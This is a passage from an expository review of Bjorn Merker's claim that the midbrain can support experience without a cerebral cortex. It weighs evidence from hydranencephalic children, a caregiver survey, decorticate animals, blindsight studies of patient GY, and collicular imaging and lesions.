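He therefore places the estimate in the dorsal pulvinar, part of the thalamus. This region connects with many high-level cortical areas and receives signals from the deeper layers of the colliculus. Unusually for the thalamus, part of it contains inhibitory cells with long, branching fibres. Merker suggests that these cells let signals from different cortical areas constrain one another until they form a consistent picture, within the few hundred milliseconds between gaze shifts. He also cites recordings in which activity in the dorsal pulvinar reflected awareness of a stimulus more closely than activity in visual areas of the cortex did.

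Merker presents this as a conjecture, and one result counts against it. In the experiment described earlier, silencing the dorsal pulvinar slowed the monkeys' choice of targets but didn't impair their perception. If this region held their experience of the world, we would expect silencing it to remove some of what they could see. But enough of the region may have kept working to prevent that loss, so the result doesn't rule out the conjecture.

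The colliculus is still important in the new version, where Merker calls it a "priority gate". It compares signals competing for the animal's attention, including signals about its needs, selects the place to turn to next, and sends this choice to the thalamus. All these choices involve directions from the same point, so the cortex can infer that point's location and include it in the best estimate as a viewpoint.

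| | 2007 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the next target is selected | Colliculus, with the zona incerta as a possible arbiter | Colliculus, mainly in its own circuits |
| Where the experienced body and world are | Midbrain in a simple form, elaborated by the cortex and thalamus | Dorsal pulvinar |
| What provides the ego-center | Possibly the zona incerta | Colliculus |

The midbrain therefore still brings needs, targets and actions together, although Merker no longer calls this a selection triangle. In the new version, this happens outside experience. He regards that as an advantage, because it would explain why people can't observe the point they look from or the decisions that move their gaze. But it also brings him closer to Behrendt, who had suggested that the midbrain works unconsciously and that experience arises in the thalamus and cortex. The 2007 article counted the dorsal thalamus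 as part of the "cortex", so in its terms the contents of human experience are no longer in the brainstem.

Merker doesn't withdraw his earlier claim about simpler animals. His 2013 paper is almost entirely about sensory experience, mostly human vision, and its reasons for rejecting the colliculus wouldn't apply to a lamprey that experienced only moving spots on a flat map. But that lamprey's midbrain would have to hold both the viewpoint and the world seen from it, and in the 2013 paper Merker assigns these to different structures.

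## Children and animals without a cerebral cortex

Merker's main evidence that the midbrain can support experience by itself comes from children and animals that have lost the cerebral cortex. If he is right, they should still notice their surroundings, want things and act on what they want. He accepts that such behaviour wouldn't prove his case, but its absence would seriously weaken it. If losing the cortex left only separate reflexes, the midbrain could hardly be combining needs, targets and actions.

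### What hydranencephaly destroys

Hydranencephaly affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 newborns, according to *Hydranencephaly in a Newborn*. It often results from a blockage of both internal carotid arteries, typically in the second trimester. The tissue these arteries supply dies, the body absorbs it, and fluid replaces it inside a normally shaped skull. *Hydranencephaly in Neonate With Prenatal Exposure to Alcohol During Pregnancy* describes how the researcher Myers reproduced the condition in monkeys. Myers tied off the carotid arteries and jugular veins of fetuses, returned the fetuses to the womb and examined their brains after birth. Earlier blockages cause worse damage.

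Hydranencephaly differs from hydrocephalus, in which excess fluid squeezes the cortex but leaves it in place. Doctors have used the older term anencephaly for various conditions in which the hemispheres fail to form or suffer massive damage. Merker calls the word a misnomer, because a brain is much more than its hemispheres.

The thalamus, basal ganglia, cerebellum and brainstem usually survive. Some cortex may also survive, most often on the lower inner surface of the occipital lobes at the back of the head, at the base of the temporal lobes or along the midline. *Cerebrolith in hydranencephaly* (Atalar, 2025) describes a scan of a 26-week fetus that shows such occipital remnants. But a remnant visible on a scan may not work, because it may have lost its connections to the thalamus or consist largely of scar tissue.

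The state of the brainstem matters just as much for Merker's argument. *Hydranencephaly* (2014), a review with a case report, notes that the condition usually spares the midbrain, but recent autopsies give some reason for caution. Fisher, Shannon and colleagues (2026), in *Post‐ischemic disruptive sequences*, reviewed 46 fetuses whose brains had been injured by a lack of blood or oxygen well before death. Three had hydranencephaly, and their injuries overlapped with a pattern defined by symmetrical damage to the tegmentum, the core of the brainstem. Fetuses that came to autopsy may have had worse injuries than children who live for years. Still, when a child with hydranencephaly responds to nothing, brainstem damage may be part of the reason, along with the missing cortex.

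Estimates of survival differ widely. *Unveiling what is absent within*, a report on anaesthesia for one patient, puts most deaths within weeks or months of birth, although survival past five is becoming more common. Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, plotted the survival of 357 people with the diagnosis and found that a small, roughly constant fraction died at each age. The oldest was in her thirties. Their data came from an internet support group for families. Parents whose baby dies within days are less likely to join one, so the curve probably overstates survival in the first weeks, but it does show that survival for many years is not limited to a few isolated cases.

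An affected newborn may look healthy, and doctors sometimes miss the condition for months. Seizures, stiff limbs and breathing problems then tend to make the first year difficult. Merker points out that doctors see most of these children during this period, when the children are least able to respond, and may never see what they can do later at home.

### Observations at home and on holiday

The paediatric neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues Holmes and Byrne visited children without a cerebral cortex at home. In *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999), they reported on four children whose neurologists had predicted a permanent vegetative state, and judged all four conscious. According to Coppola's *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (2023), the children played with toys and told them apart, preferred some kinds of music to others, and became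 anxious around strangers.

Science News describes one of the children, a girl whose scan after birth showed almost no cortex. A neurologist had compared her brain to a reptile's. When Shewmon first visited, she was five and had trouble sitting up without help. She smiled when he was friendly to her and looked at objects he brought close. She brightened at happy songs and often cried at sad ones. During car rides she cried when the car stopped and calmed down when it moved again.

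All four children had caregivers who had bonded with them and ignored the prognosis. Shewmon thought this was why they did so well, and that the usual prognosis is self-fulfilling because a child treated as a "vegetable" gets too little stimulation to develop. These cases can show what is possible with hydranencephaly, but not what is typical. All four children also had small remnants of cortex.

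Merker gathered less formal observations of many more children. In February 2003 he joined the support group, which Barb Aleman had founded, and by the time of his 2007 article he had read more than 26,000 messages between its members. He saved about 1,200 that contained informative observations or revealing incidents. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between 10 months and 5 years old. The week included visits to Disney World, and he recorded four hours of video.

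He found them alert for much of the day. They turned towards sounds and, less readily, towards conspicuous sights. They smiled and laughed when pleased, and cried or arched their backs when they disliked something. While playing with them, a familiar adult could take some of them from smiling to giggling to great excitement. A few took the initiative by kicking at trinkets hanging in a frame or using a switch to turn on a favourite toy.

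Merker already had a theory to support when he made these observations. He decided which messages were informative, and parents are more likely to write about a day their child laughed than about an uneventful one. The week with the families was a social gathering rather than an experiment, so he could not separate what the children did on their own from what the adults encouraged.

### The family survey

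Aleman and Merker later put the same questions to 108 caregivers. Aleman ran the survey online from March 2006 to May 2007 and recruited through the support group and a related website, which together reached about 200 families. Most of the 408 questions were about practical care, but 106 had some bearing on whether the child was conscious. Between 87 and 96 caregivers answered each of the questions below.

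| Question (shortened) | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does your child feel pain? | 96% |
| Can your child hear? | 93% |
| Does your child know you and the immediate family? | 91% |
| Does your child smile? | 89% |
| Does your child turn their head to sound? | 86% |
| Can your child call attention to themselves? | 67% |
| Does your child anticipate events? | 37% |
| Can your child see? | 31% (another 39% said "sometimes") |
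| Can your child activate switches purposefully? | 31% |
| Can you build up play that gets your child more and more excited? | 31% |
| Can your child make choices? | 27% |
| Does your child reach for objects? | 26% |
| Have you ever seen your child turn to, touch or rub a part that hurt? | 9% |

Aleman and Merker were fairly confident in calling an ability typical of the condition only if at least 75% of respondents agreed on it. By this rule, a typical child with hydranencephaly hears, recognises familiar voices, tells family from strangers, smiles, cries and reacts to pain. The evidence for initiative was inconclusive. Fewer than a third of caregivers reported the games and use of switches that Merker had found so telling in 2007.

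Parents might see more in a child than is there, but Aleman and Merker argue that their respondents passed up easy chances to exaggerate. Most parents would be glad to see a child rub a sore spot or give a hug, yet 91% had never seen their child rub a sore spot and 74% said their child did not give hugs. The caregivers also correctly identified sight as the weaker sense, although they were unlikely to know the neurological reason. These answers make wholesale exaggeration unlikely, but they are less reassuring about questions that require interpretation. A parent can see whether a child reaches for a toy, but has to infer from a smile or a turn of the head that the child "knows" them.

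Selection bias is a more serious problem. Parents who join a support group and work through 408 questions are probably more involved than most, and their children may be healthier, although Aleman and Merker saw no reason to think their sample unrepresentative. They remark on how unresponsive some people with hydranencephaly are in institutions, and suggest that loving care may be necessary for the children's abilities to develop. But families may also find it easier to keep a less severely damaged child at home, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

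Nobody examined the children or compared the caregivers' answers with brain scans. The caregivers had watched the children in different circumstances and states of health, and 29 of the children had already died, so some caregivers answered from memory.

### Cases with no cortex at all

In a few cases, doctors found no working cortex that could explain what a child did. In 1926, the neurologist Eduard Gamper described a girl with anencephaly whom he had filmed while she was in his care. She had smiled, but when he examined her brain under the microscope after her death, he found no neural tissue above the thalamus, and even the thalamus had not been functional. Merker concludes that the human brainstem can produce a specifically human smile, which differs from the expressions of apes. The conclusion seems sound, but a smile is a movement and doesn't show that she was pleased.

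Coppola describes a more recent case of a three-year-old girl in whom radiologists found no cortex. Her EEG was flat and slow, and she couldn't walk without support. Clinicians who had seen her told Coppola that she was not in a vegetative state and "definitely felt emotions". She recognised her mother's voice, laughed, cried and played with her mother in a way that seemed partly intentional. She also seemed to feel pain but did not locate its source, which matches the survey. This case is better evidence than Gamper's because it includes social behaviour. But the evidence consists of clinicians' impressions, and a scan can miss small remnants of cortex that a microscope would reveal.

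In another of Coppola's cases, an autopsy found no neocortex, the six-layered tissue that makes up most of the human cortex. The patient had learned through sensory rewards and had turned their head in apparent discomfort, but was stiff and had been diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. Either the diagnosis was wrong or simple learning can occur without awareness, and both possibilities make it harder to infer consciousness directly from behaviour.

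### What rats, cats and monkeys can still do

Experiments on animals avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers choose what to remove and can compare the animals with intact ones. Merker relies mainly on a 1990 publication by Ian Whishaw, who studied rats whose cerebral cortex had been removed. In an ordinary cage, a casual observer would not notice that such a rat was different, but an expert could tell from its posture and movements.

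| Behaviour | What decorticate rats can do | Deficits |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Eat by themselves | Hoard food poorly |
| Mating | Both sexes mate with intact partners | Omit some steps and perform others abnormally |
| Rearing young | Raise pups to maturity, if they lost the cortex as newborns | Care for them less well in some respects |
| Play | Play much as intact rats do | Minor differences |
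| Learning | Match intact rats on several tests | Fail more complex ones |
| Movement | Stand, climb, swim, groom and defend themselves | Lose some skilled movements |

Cats that lose the cortex in infancy also move purposefully and find their way by sight and touch. They can learn to use a visual cue to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze. Coppola reports that they are indistinguishable from other cats in their first month, but that differences, mostly in social behaviour, grow with age.

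Removing the cortex in infancy leaves the rest of the brain time to reorganise, and the same could be true of children who lose their cortex before birth. David Edelman, in a commentary on Merker's article, suggested that deeper structures might develop further when the cortex is missing. Merker had said no such explanation was necessary. The animal evidence partly supports him. According to Coppola, rats and cats have surprisingly similar deficits whether they lose the cortex as adults or as newborns, although those that lose it as newborns do better in some respects, such as maternal care. Animals operated on as adults still eat, mate, learn and show fear and anger, but researchers mostly report that expressions of joy disappear.

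Monkeys fare much worse than rats without a cortex. In 1914 Karplus and Kreidl described seven macaques that survived for more than a day after two operations, each removing one hemisphere. Only one recovered substantially. One macaque moved all around its cage, sat up and called much like a healthy monkey, but its face was expressionless and it could not feed itself. The surgery had also removed part of its basal ganglia, so its deficits were not due to the loss of cortex alone. These old operations were too crude to show how much a primate can do without a cortex, but the results make it risky to generalise from rats to people.

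"Decorticate" can also mean different things. In another commentary, the neurobiologist Walter Freeman pointed out that mammals have an older, three-layered cortex, which includes the hippocampus and the main olfactory areas, as well as the neocortex. He described how placing potassium chloride on the surface of a rat's brain sets off a wave of activity that exhausts the neocortex for several hours but does not spread to the older cortex. When Freeman watched this done, the rat's behaviour hardly seemed to change. But when surgeons removed all the cortex and the striatum and left an "island" of hypothalamus, he saw only blind reactions and no sign of consciousness. Freeman thought that the older cortex integrated intentional behaviour, and asked Merker how much of it his decorticate animals had kept.

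The more drastic operation also removed the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, so the comparison doesn't show that losing the older cortex made the difference. Whichever loss was responsible, the result is a problem for Merker. He acknowledges that some of what decorticate animals do depends on what remains of the basal ganglia and the base of the forebrain. The animals therefore show that mammals can behave coherently without a neocortex, but not that the midbrain would be enough.

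### Could the remaining cortex explain it?

Several commentators thought that remnants of cortex might account for the children's behaviour. Watkins and Rees suggested that these remnants could have produced states of awareness. Anton Coenen held that the midbrain can keep a child awake, but that experience requires the thalamus and cortex. He thought that if the children did experience something, parts of these structures must still be working.

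Merker replies that remnants of cortex do not explain what children with hydranencephaly perceive. The children hear well and see badly, as the survey confirmed, even though occipital cortex, which processes vision, often survives and auditory cortex hardly ever does. The auditory pathways in their brainstem are intact, but the optic nerve is often damaged because one of the affected arteries supplies it with blood.

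The evidence from hearing supports this argument strongly. A child who recognises a parent's voice without any auditory cortex must be using other tissue, and the brainstem is the obvious candidate. The evidence from sight adds little, because a damaged optic nerve would cause poor vision even if the occipital cortex worked normally.

The argument also does not fully answer Coenen. Merker's comparison shows where the children's hearing comes from, but not what makes them conscious of what they hear. The brainstem might analyse a mother's voice and pass the result to a surviving patch of cortex near the midline, and the child's experience of the voice might depend on that patch.

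*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* gives a reason to doubt that isolated remnants of cortex do much. It reports recordings from 10 children before and after surgeons treating their epilepsy disconnected part of the cortex but left it in place. After the operation, the isolated cortex produced slow, sleep-like waves even while the children were awake. A remnant that has lost its connections in hydranencephaly might do the same, but some remnants may still have working connections.

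Daniel Collerton and Elaine Perry proposed a more direct test. Merker's case would be stronger, they said, if he could show no link between how much cortex a child has left and how conscious the child seems. Researchers would need to scan a large group of children, check which remnants of cortex were active and connected, and have people who had not seen the scans rate the children's behaviour. They would also have to measure brainstem damage, because a larger injury might affect both regions and make the cortex look more important than it is. The survey recorded only the diagnosis, so it couldn't test this.

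### Responsiveness or a choice among needs?

Even if the brainstem produces all of this behaviour, only some of it is relevant to the selection triangle. About three quarters of the caregivers who answered the question said their child startled easily, but a startle requires no comparison between needs or targets. Turning towards a voice involves a target, and crying from hunger links a need to an action, but neither requires all three choices to affect one another.

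Nearly all the children react to pain, but hardly any turn to or touch the part that hurts. In most people, pain determines both a target, the sore place, and an action, such as rubbing it. In these children, pain seems to cause distress without directing behaviour at its source. Poor limb control could explain why a child doesn't rub a sore knee, but it less easily explains why the child doesn't turn towards it.

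Some caregivers described behaviour that comes closer to the evidence Merker needs. One boy squealed when he was in the living room and his family was in the kitchen, and kept squealing until someone came to talk to him. Another child would at first take a bottle only from their mother, so hunger alone didn't determine the response. Of 55 caregivers who explained when their child called for attention, 31 mentioned social situations and 11 mentioned bodily needs such as hunger. Six mentioned both. A simpler rule, such as "squeal until you hear a familiar voice", could still produce much of this behaviour.

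The children who use switches are the best candidates for a proper test, because pressing a switch requires little movement. An experimenter could give a child one switch that plays a favourite tune and another that plays a parent's voice. If the child usually preferred the tune but chose the voice after an hour of music, the child's current need would be changing the choice of target and action. Swapping the switches' positions would rule out a habit of pressing on one side.

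Decorticate rats provide better evidence, because a rat must be in the right hormonal state to mate and must adjust its posture in response to a moving partner. Even so, a separate mechanism for each activity might be enough to explain this behavior. Tyrrell's simulated animals also fed, fled and mated, some using only a formula for each drive. To test the triangle, researchers would have to make a decorticate rat both hungry and thirsty and see whether it took distance and heading into account when it chose between food and water.

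### Automatic behaviour and the sleep test

Behrendt, who doubted that Merker's midbrain simulation was conscious, also doubted that the children's smiles and cries showed consciousness. He thought it more parsimonious to treat them as automatic patterns set off by suitable stimuli, and again cited blindsight. Coppola accepts that the behaviour could be automatic, but argues from parsimony that such complex behaviour is probably accompanied by experience. Parsimony can't settle the disagreement, because Behrendt's explanation assumes fewer experiences while Coppola's avoids making an exception for creatures without a cortex.

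Sam Doesburg and Lawrence Ward used Merker's own example of the box jellyfish to argue against him. The jellyfish hunts, mates and avoids obstacles, and if it can do all this without experience, perhaps the children can also act without it. Merker can answer that the children have the right arrangement of connections and the jellyfish doesn't. But that answer relies on his theory of which arrangement is right, so the children's behaviour no longer supports the theory independently. Aleman and Merker also argue from the absence seizures that many of the children have, from which they seem to "come back".

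The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini suggested a test that doesn't depend on waking behaviour. People's sleep alternates between phases, and vivid dreams are typical of the rapid eye movement (REM) phase. In *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, Piccinini proposed that a similar difference between phases in children with hydranencephaly would be evidence of phenomenal consciousness. The mother of an eight-year-old girl wrote to him that her daughter's eyes often moved rapidly during sleep. A grandmother who had raised a child with the condition told Piccinini, in *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex*, that he had "ignored reality".

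A mother's observation can't establish REM sleep, which also involves characteristic brain activity and a loss of muscle tone. Nigel Pedersen made this point in a comment on Piccinini's post. His more basic objection was that the circuits for sleeping and waking are part of the vegetative brain, so a sleep phase resembling REM wouldn't show that anyone was dreaming. His objection seems right. Researchers link REM sleep with dreams because people who have a cortex wake up and describe them, and the test would have to assume that the link also holds without a cortex.

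*Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) discusses Smith's argument that the children have experiences, or phenomenal consciousness, but lack normal access consciousness, in which information is available for thought and deliberate action. Smith based this on the children's different emotional responses to their main caregiver and to strangers. Phenomenal consciousness without normal access fits what Merker means by a simple, primary consciousness. But the responses show only that the children can tell people apart, so Behrendt's objection applies to Smith's argument too.

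### Pain relief

Doctors have to decide how to treat these children before anyone settles the theory. Merker reports that medical staff are often surprised when parents ask for pain relief for a child who is crying during an invasive procedure. K. J. S. Anand pointed out in his commentary that doctors similarly used to think newborn babies were insensitive to pain, and routinely operated on them without adequate anaesthesia.

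Anand blamed medicine's definition of pain, which gives too much weight to what patients can say. He noted that older people with dementia receive fewer and smaller doses of painkillers than comparable people without it. Marshall Devor, another commentator, doubted that the cortex produces pain at all. Stimulating the cortex of an awake patient almost never hurts, epileptic seizures that spread through it are seldom painful, and even massive damage to it doesn't eliminate pain. But stimulating certain places in the thalamus and brainstem readily causes pain. Devor acknowledged that a reaction to injury doesn't prove that anyone feels it, but his evidence makes it unsafe to assume that a child without a cortex feels nothing.

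The case for pain relief therefore doesn't depend on the selection triangle or on certainty that the child feels pain. Roland Brusseau and George Mashour argued that the mere possibility of pain in a fetus makes appropriate anaesthesia obligatory, and the same reasoning applies at least as strongly to a child who cries. The drugs may be unnecessary, but withholding them could mean operating on a child who is suffering. The drugs do carry risks for children with breathing problems and seizures, so an anaesthetist has to choose them carefully, but these risks don't justify withholding pain relief.

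Andersson (2020), in *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?*, asks what kind of care would respect these children's human rights. If the children can suffer, they can perhaps also enjoy things, and good care would then include company, music and play. Of the 98 caregivers who described their child's general mood in the survey, 58 chose "happy".

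## Evidence that human awareness depends on the cortex

Unlike children without a cortex, adults with smaller injuries to the cortex can often describe what they experience. Some report seeing nothing in part of their visual field even though their colliculus responds to what is there. How much this matters for Merker's account depends on which claim about the midbrain is being considered.

| Claim | Meaning | What would count against it |
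|---|---|---|
| The midbrain enables awareness | It keeps the rest of the brain in a state in which awareness is possible | Awareness in someone whose midbrain has stopped working |
| The midbrain shapes awareness | It helps determine what a person is aware of at a given moment | Normal changes in what a person is aware of after the midbrain has lost its influence |
| The midbrain suffices for awareness | It can produce some experience without a cortex | A working midbrain in someone who experiences nothing |

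Hardly anyone disputes that the midbrain enables awareness. Merker also claims that it shapes awareness in an intact brain and, more tentatively, that it suffices for awareness in a brain without a cortex. Gualtiero Piccinini, in his commentary, thought that Merker had done little to support the last claim.

### Blindsight

People who lose the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain usually say they are blind in the opposite half of their visual field. Yet when researchers ask them to guess, some can point to a light on the blind side or tell which way something moved far more often than expected by chance. The psychologist Larry Weiskrantz named this ability blindsight. According to *Have I Been Touched?*, it can occur even in people who have lost the cortex of a whole hemisphere.

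Weiskrantz had earlier removed the primary visual cortex of a rhesus monkey, Helen, who then seemed completely blind. *Phenomenal consciousness* describes how one of his students wondered why Helen couldn't see with her midbrain, as a frog does, and began playing with her and offering her treats. Within a few hours she was reaching for pieces of apple. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor. Helen could not report whether she had any visual experience while doing this, but human patients can, and they typically deny it.

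John Schlag, another commentator, argued that the colliculus can't play a major part in adult consciousness if conscious sight disappears while the colliculus is intact. Susanne Watkins and Geraint Rees cited brain scans showing that the colliculus can respond to movement on a patient's blind side, and that its activity can vary with the emotion on a face the patient denies seeing. They concluded that collicular activity alone is not enough for awareness, at least after damage to the primary visual cortex.

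A later experiment with 12 patients supports them. *Human subcortical pathways automatically detect collision trajectory without attention and awareness* reports that the colliculus on the damaged side of the brain was sensitive to whether an object on the blind side was on course to hit the patient. Four of the patients also took a test of what they could see, and all four denied seeing anything on the blind side.

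However, the colliculus may not guide the patients' guesses. Some fibres run from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the visual relay in the thalamus, straight to visual areas outside the primary visual cortex. *Lamination, Borders, and Thalamic Projections of the Primary Visual Cortex* describes macaques that could still locate bright targets after damage to the primary visual cortex, but lost this ability when researchers inactivated the relay. *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, published in October 2026, attributes to the colliculus a critical role in the eye movements that survive such damage. Both routes probably contribute. The objection to Merker doesn't depend on which matters more, because the colliculus is active in these patients and they still report no experience.

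A better reason to doubt that blindsight is a fair test of the colliculus comes from Katz and colleagues' work in macaques, where silencing the thalamic relay almost abolished the colliculus's visual responses. If the human colliculus depends on the cortex to a similar degree, the colliculus of patients with blindsight has lost much of its normal input, although some of its responses may recover with time.

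### The man who matched his blind side

Merker answered the objection with evidence from GY, the most studied blindsight patient. GY lost his left visual cortex in a road accident at age eight. For years he said that he was aware of "something" on his blind side but that this was not seeing.

Stoerig and Barth (2001), in *Low-level phenomenal vision despite unilateral destruction of primary visual cortex*, found that GY's responses depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. They flashed a small light at many points in his visual field. He hardly ever responded on the blind side when they asked him to press a button if he saw the light, but he responded to lights well inside the blind area when they asked him to press it if he was aware of the light.

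They then tried to create a display for his good side that would resemble whatever he experienced on the other. They began in 1996 with a flashed bar, which they faded, blurred, covered with random blobs and changed from light to dark. Whenever GY could see the altered bar at all, he said it was simply visual and did not match the experience on his other side.

In 1997, researchers showed GY a moving bar on his blind side. On his sighted side, they showed a faint textured bar against a background of the same texture, so that only its movement made it visible. GY accepted the two as a match, and did so again in 2000. A version without the middle of the movement matched even better, so he may have sensed only that something appeared and disappeared on his blind side.

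He also performed similarly with the matched displays. Guessing would give 50% in each of these tasks.

| Task | Correct on good side | Correct on blind side |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of movement, 1997 | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Direction of movement, 2000 | 77% | 71% |
| Tilt of the bar, 1997 | 55% | 65% |
| Tilt of the bar, 2000 | 54% | 56% |

Stoerig and Barth reasoned that GY experiences what he sees on his good side, so anything that matches it must also be an experience. Merker concluded that losing the primary visual cortex had not abolished GY's visual experience. Perhaps GY had only meant that he saw no solid, well-formed objects. Merker thought that the activity in the colliculus might even be GY's experience, since he would expect a midbrain to provide faint movement against a featureless background. He saw no reason to draw radical conclusions from blindsight until other patients had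 taken the matching test.

The test casts doubt on the assumption that a patient who denies seeing has no visual experience, but it is much weaker as evidence for the midbrain. Stoerig and Barth wrote that the vision they studied in GY "is not blindsight", because he was aware of the stimuli. They linked it to changes in other visual areas of his cortex after years of practice. Giaschi and Good (2003), in *Conscious visual abilities in a patient with early bilateral occipital damage*, summarise a preliminary brain-imaging study that also points away from the colliculus. The colliculus was active when the patient was unaware of moving stimuli, but activity shifted to visual areas near the primary visual cortex and to part of the prefrontal cortex when the patient was aware of them. If collicular activity were the experience, the colliculus should have been at least as active when the patient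 was aware.

### Unconscious vision or poor vision?

The philosopher Ian Phillips gave a more general reply to the argument from blindsight in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021). He thinks patients see consciously on the blind side, but so poorly and strangely that they are reluctant to call it seeing.

Suppose a light produces a signal of 3 in a patient's visual system, while random activity produces 1. A patient who reports a light only when the signal exceeds 5 will always deny seeing it. But if an experimenter asks which of two moments contained the light, the patient can compare the two signals and correctly choose the moment with the stronger one. The same weak signal can therefore lead to both a correct guess and a denial of seeing anything. Explaining both answers doesn't require two separate kinds of vision, though the example doesn't prove that the weak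 signal is conscious.

Some patients with apparent blindsight may have some awareness of what they see. *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998) reports that GY's ability to tell stimuli apart on his blind side was correlated with his awareness of them. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in patient GR, but a third experiment found evidence that her vision was conscious but severely degraded. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) tested a woman whose left primary visual cortex was completely destroyed. Whether she appeared to have blindsight or degraded conscious vision depended on how they measured her awareness.

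In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, but deny that this awareness explains what the patients can do. They point out that the woman studied by Mazzi and colleagues performed at chance in four of five tasks and still reported awareness more than half the time. A patient may learn to notice a side effect of the stimulus, such as an eye movement, and so know that something appeared without experiencing what it was. This would also explain why GY so often reported being aware of lights he didn't see.

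Their strongest evidence comes from an experiment that Navindra Persaud and colleagues published in 2011. They gave GY weaker stimuli on his good side, so that he performed equally well on both sides. He reported awareness in 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers on the blind side, so a general reluctance to commit himself probably doesn't explain the difference in reported awareness. But his bets on that side were a poorer guide to which answers were right, as if he knew he usually did well but not on which trials.

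Phillips could reply that GY applied a stricter standard to the blind side because his experiences there were so unusual. Michel and Lau doubt that people can adjust their standards so flexibly, and they cite a second result that doesn't depend on any fixed standard. How well someone can tell which of two moments contained a light can be used to calculate how well they should detect it in a single moment. Comparing two moments doubles the separation between the possible answers but multiplies the random variation by only √2, so sensitivity should be √2, or about 1.4, times as high in the comparison as in single detection.

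GY's results fitted this prediction on his good side and, for moving stimuli, on his blind side. For stationary stimuli on his blind side, he detected single presentations less well than the formula predicts. Phillips thinks this happened because GY's standard varied from trial to trial. Michel and Lau suggest that it varied because he had no conscious experience to keep it steady. Both explanations fit the results, but the difference between moving and stationary stimuli is what one would expect if GY consciously perceived only the moving ones.

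Researchers still dispute whether the visual processing that survives damage to the visual cortex produces awareness. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, published in March 2026, notes that blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose among four levels of experience instead of answering yes or no, though it doesn't rule blindsight out. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, from December 2025, treats the question as open.

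If Phillips is right, blindsight isn't evidence about which parts of the brain consciousness requires. That would remove an objection to Merker's account without supporting it, since the patients' poor vision could depend on their remaining cortex. If Michel and Lau are right, collicular activity in an adult with this damage isn't enough for awareness that the person can report.

Merker could still say that the midbrain produces a separate experience that never reaches the parts of the cortex a patient needs for speech. He already holds that the rich scene from the cortex would keep a person from noticing the midbrain's sparse map. This defence is coherent, but it means no adult's report could count against the claim that the midbrain is sufficient for experience.

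### Scans and injuries of the human colliculus

Merker predicted that one conscious content would never replace another without the involvement of the upper brainstem, even if the eyes stayed still. He found support in a brain-imaging study that Watkins, Rees and colleagues had published in 2006. They used an illusion in which a single flash, accompanied by two beeps, can look like two flashes. The illusion doesn't occur every time, so they could compare trials in which the flash and beeps were identical but people saw different things. The colliculus, which is part of the upper brainstem, responded differently when people experienced the illusion, even though they kept their eyes on the centre of the screen throughout.

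Watkins and Rees concluded only that the colliculus might be part of a network that shapes awareness, without having a special position in it. Activity in the early visual cortex had changed in a similar way, so their scans couldn't show that the colliculus caused the change in experience. Other researchers had found that activity in the lateral geniculate nucleus also follows awareness when each eye receives a different image and people see the two alternately.

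They also doubted that the colliculus was strictly necessary. People can see colours that stimulate only the eye's short-wave cones, which send no direct signals to the colliculus. Surgeons can also make a patient see something by electrically stimulating the visual cortex, which bypasses the route from the eye to the midbrain. Merker replied that the colliculus receives most of its information about such stimuli from the cortex, through fibres that descend to successive layers of the colliculus. A stimulus could therefore involve the colliculus without a direct signal from the eye. This answers both examples, although neither experiment shows that the colliculus took part.

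Merker found it harder to explain the case of a patient whom Weddell described in 2004. A tumour was growing in the roof of the patient's midbrain, and emergency surgery to drain fluid had also damaged the frontal cortex. At different stages, the patient neglected things on the left or on the right, which suggests that the midbrain had helped determine what entered awareness. But the patient could still detect lights in a standard visual field test.

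Noticing a light means that one conscious content has replaced another. If the tumour had completely cut off the colliculus from the thalamus and cortex, this replacement happened without the colliculus, and Merker's prediction was wrong. He conceded that Watkins and Rees were "perfectly correct" and that he had to refine his account. He suggested that competition explained the difference, because the test presents lights one at a time, whereas neglect affects the choice between rival stimuli.

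That revision agrees well with the results from macaques. With part of the colliculus silenced, they could still look at a lone target but often chose wrongly among several. The revision also narrows the claim about shaping, because the colliculus would help determine what people are aware of when several things compete, but a single stimulus could become conscious without it. Weddell's case can't firmly establish even this narrower claim, because the tumour spread into the thalamus and nobody knows exactly how much of the colliculus it had destroyed at each stage.

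Daniel Collerton and Elaine Perry added that damage to the colliculus generally impairs orienting rather than consciousness. Strokes in the brainstem often disturb consciousness severely, but they attributed this to the loss of fibres that carry chemical signals up to the thalamus and cortex. If so, those strokes show how the brainstem enables awareness but are not evidence for or against the selection triangle.

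They saw a similar problem with the action corner of the triangle. Parkinson's disease destroys cells in the substantia nigra and severely disrupts the basal ganglia. Some patients have visual hallucinations, which might be expected if the basal ganglia help to shape awareness. But when the basal ganglia work better or worse from hour to hour, the change shows mainly in the patients' movements. Fluctuations in consciousness are more typical of dementia with Lewy bodies, a related disease that damages much more of the brain.

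### Awake without signs of awareness

Vegetative patients, many of whom have massive damage to the cortex on both sides, are awake but show no sign of awareness. In *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, Coenen (2007) offered an analogy that would explain this. He compared the midbrain, which keeps a person awake, to a car's engine, and the thalamus and cortex to the rest of the car, without which the engine can run but nobody can drive anywhere.

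Merker's main reply is that cortical damage in an adult also disrupts the brainstem. Sprague's cats show that this can happen, because they responded better once a second operation had released the midbrain from inhibition.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that midbrain suppression keeps vegetative patients unaware. If it does, lifting the suppression should restore some awareness even when the cortex is beyond repair. Douglas Watt noted in 2007 that attempts to treat severe disorders of consciousness by electrically stimulating the brainstem or thalamus had mostly failed. This doesn't refute Merker, since crude stimulation may not restore a delicate balance, but nobody has established that these patients can recover as the cats did.

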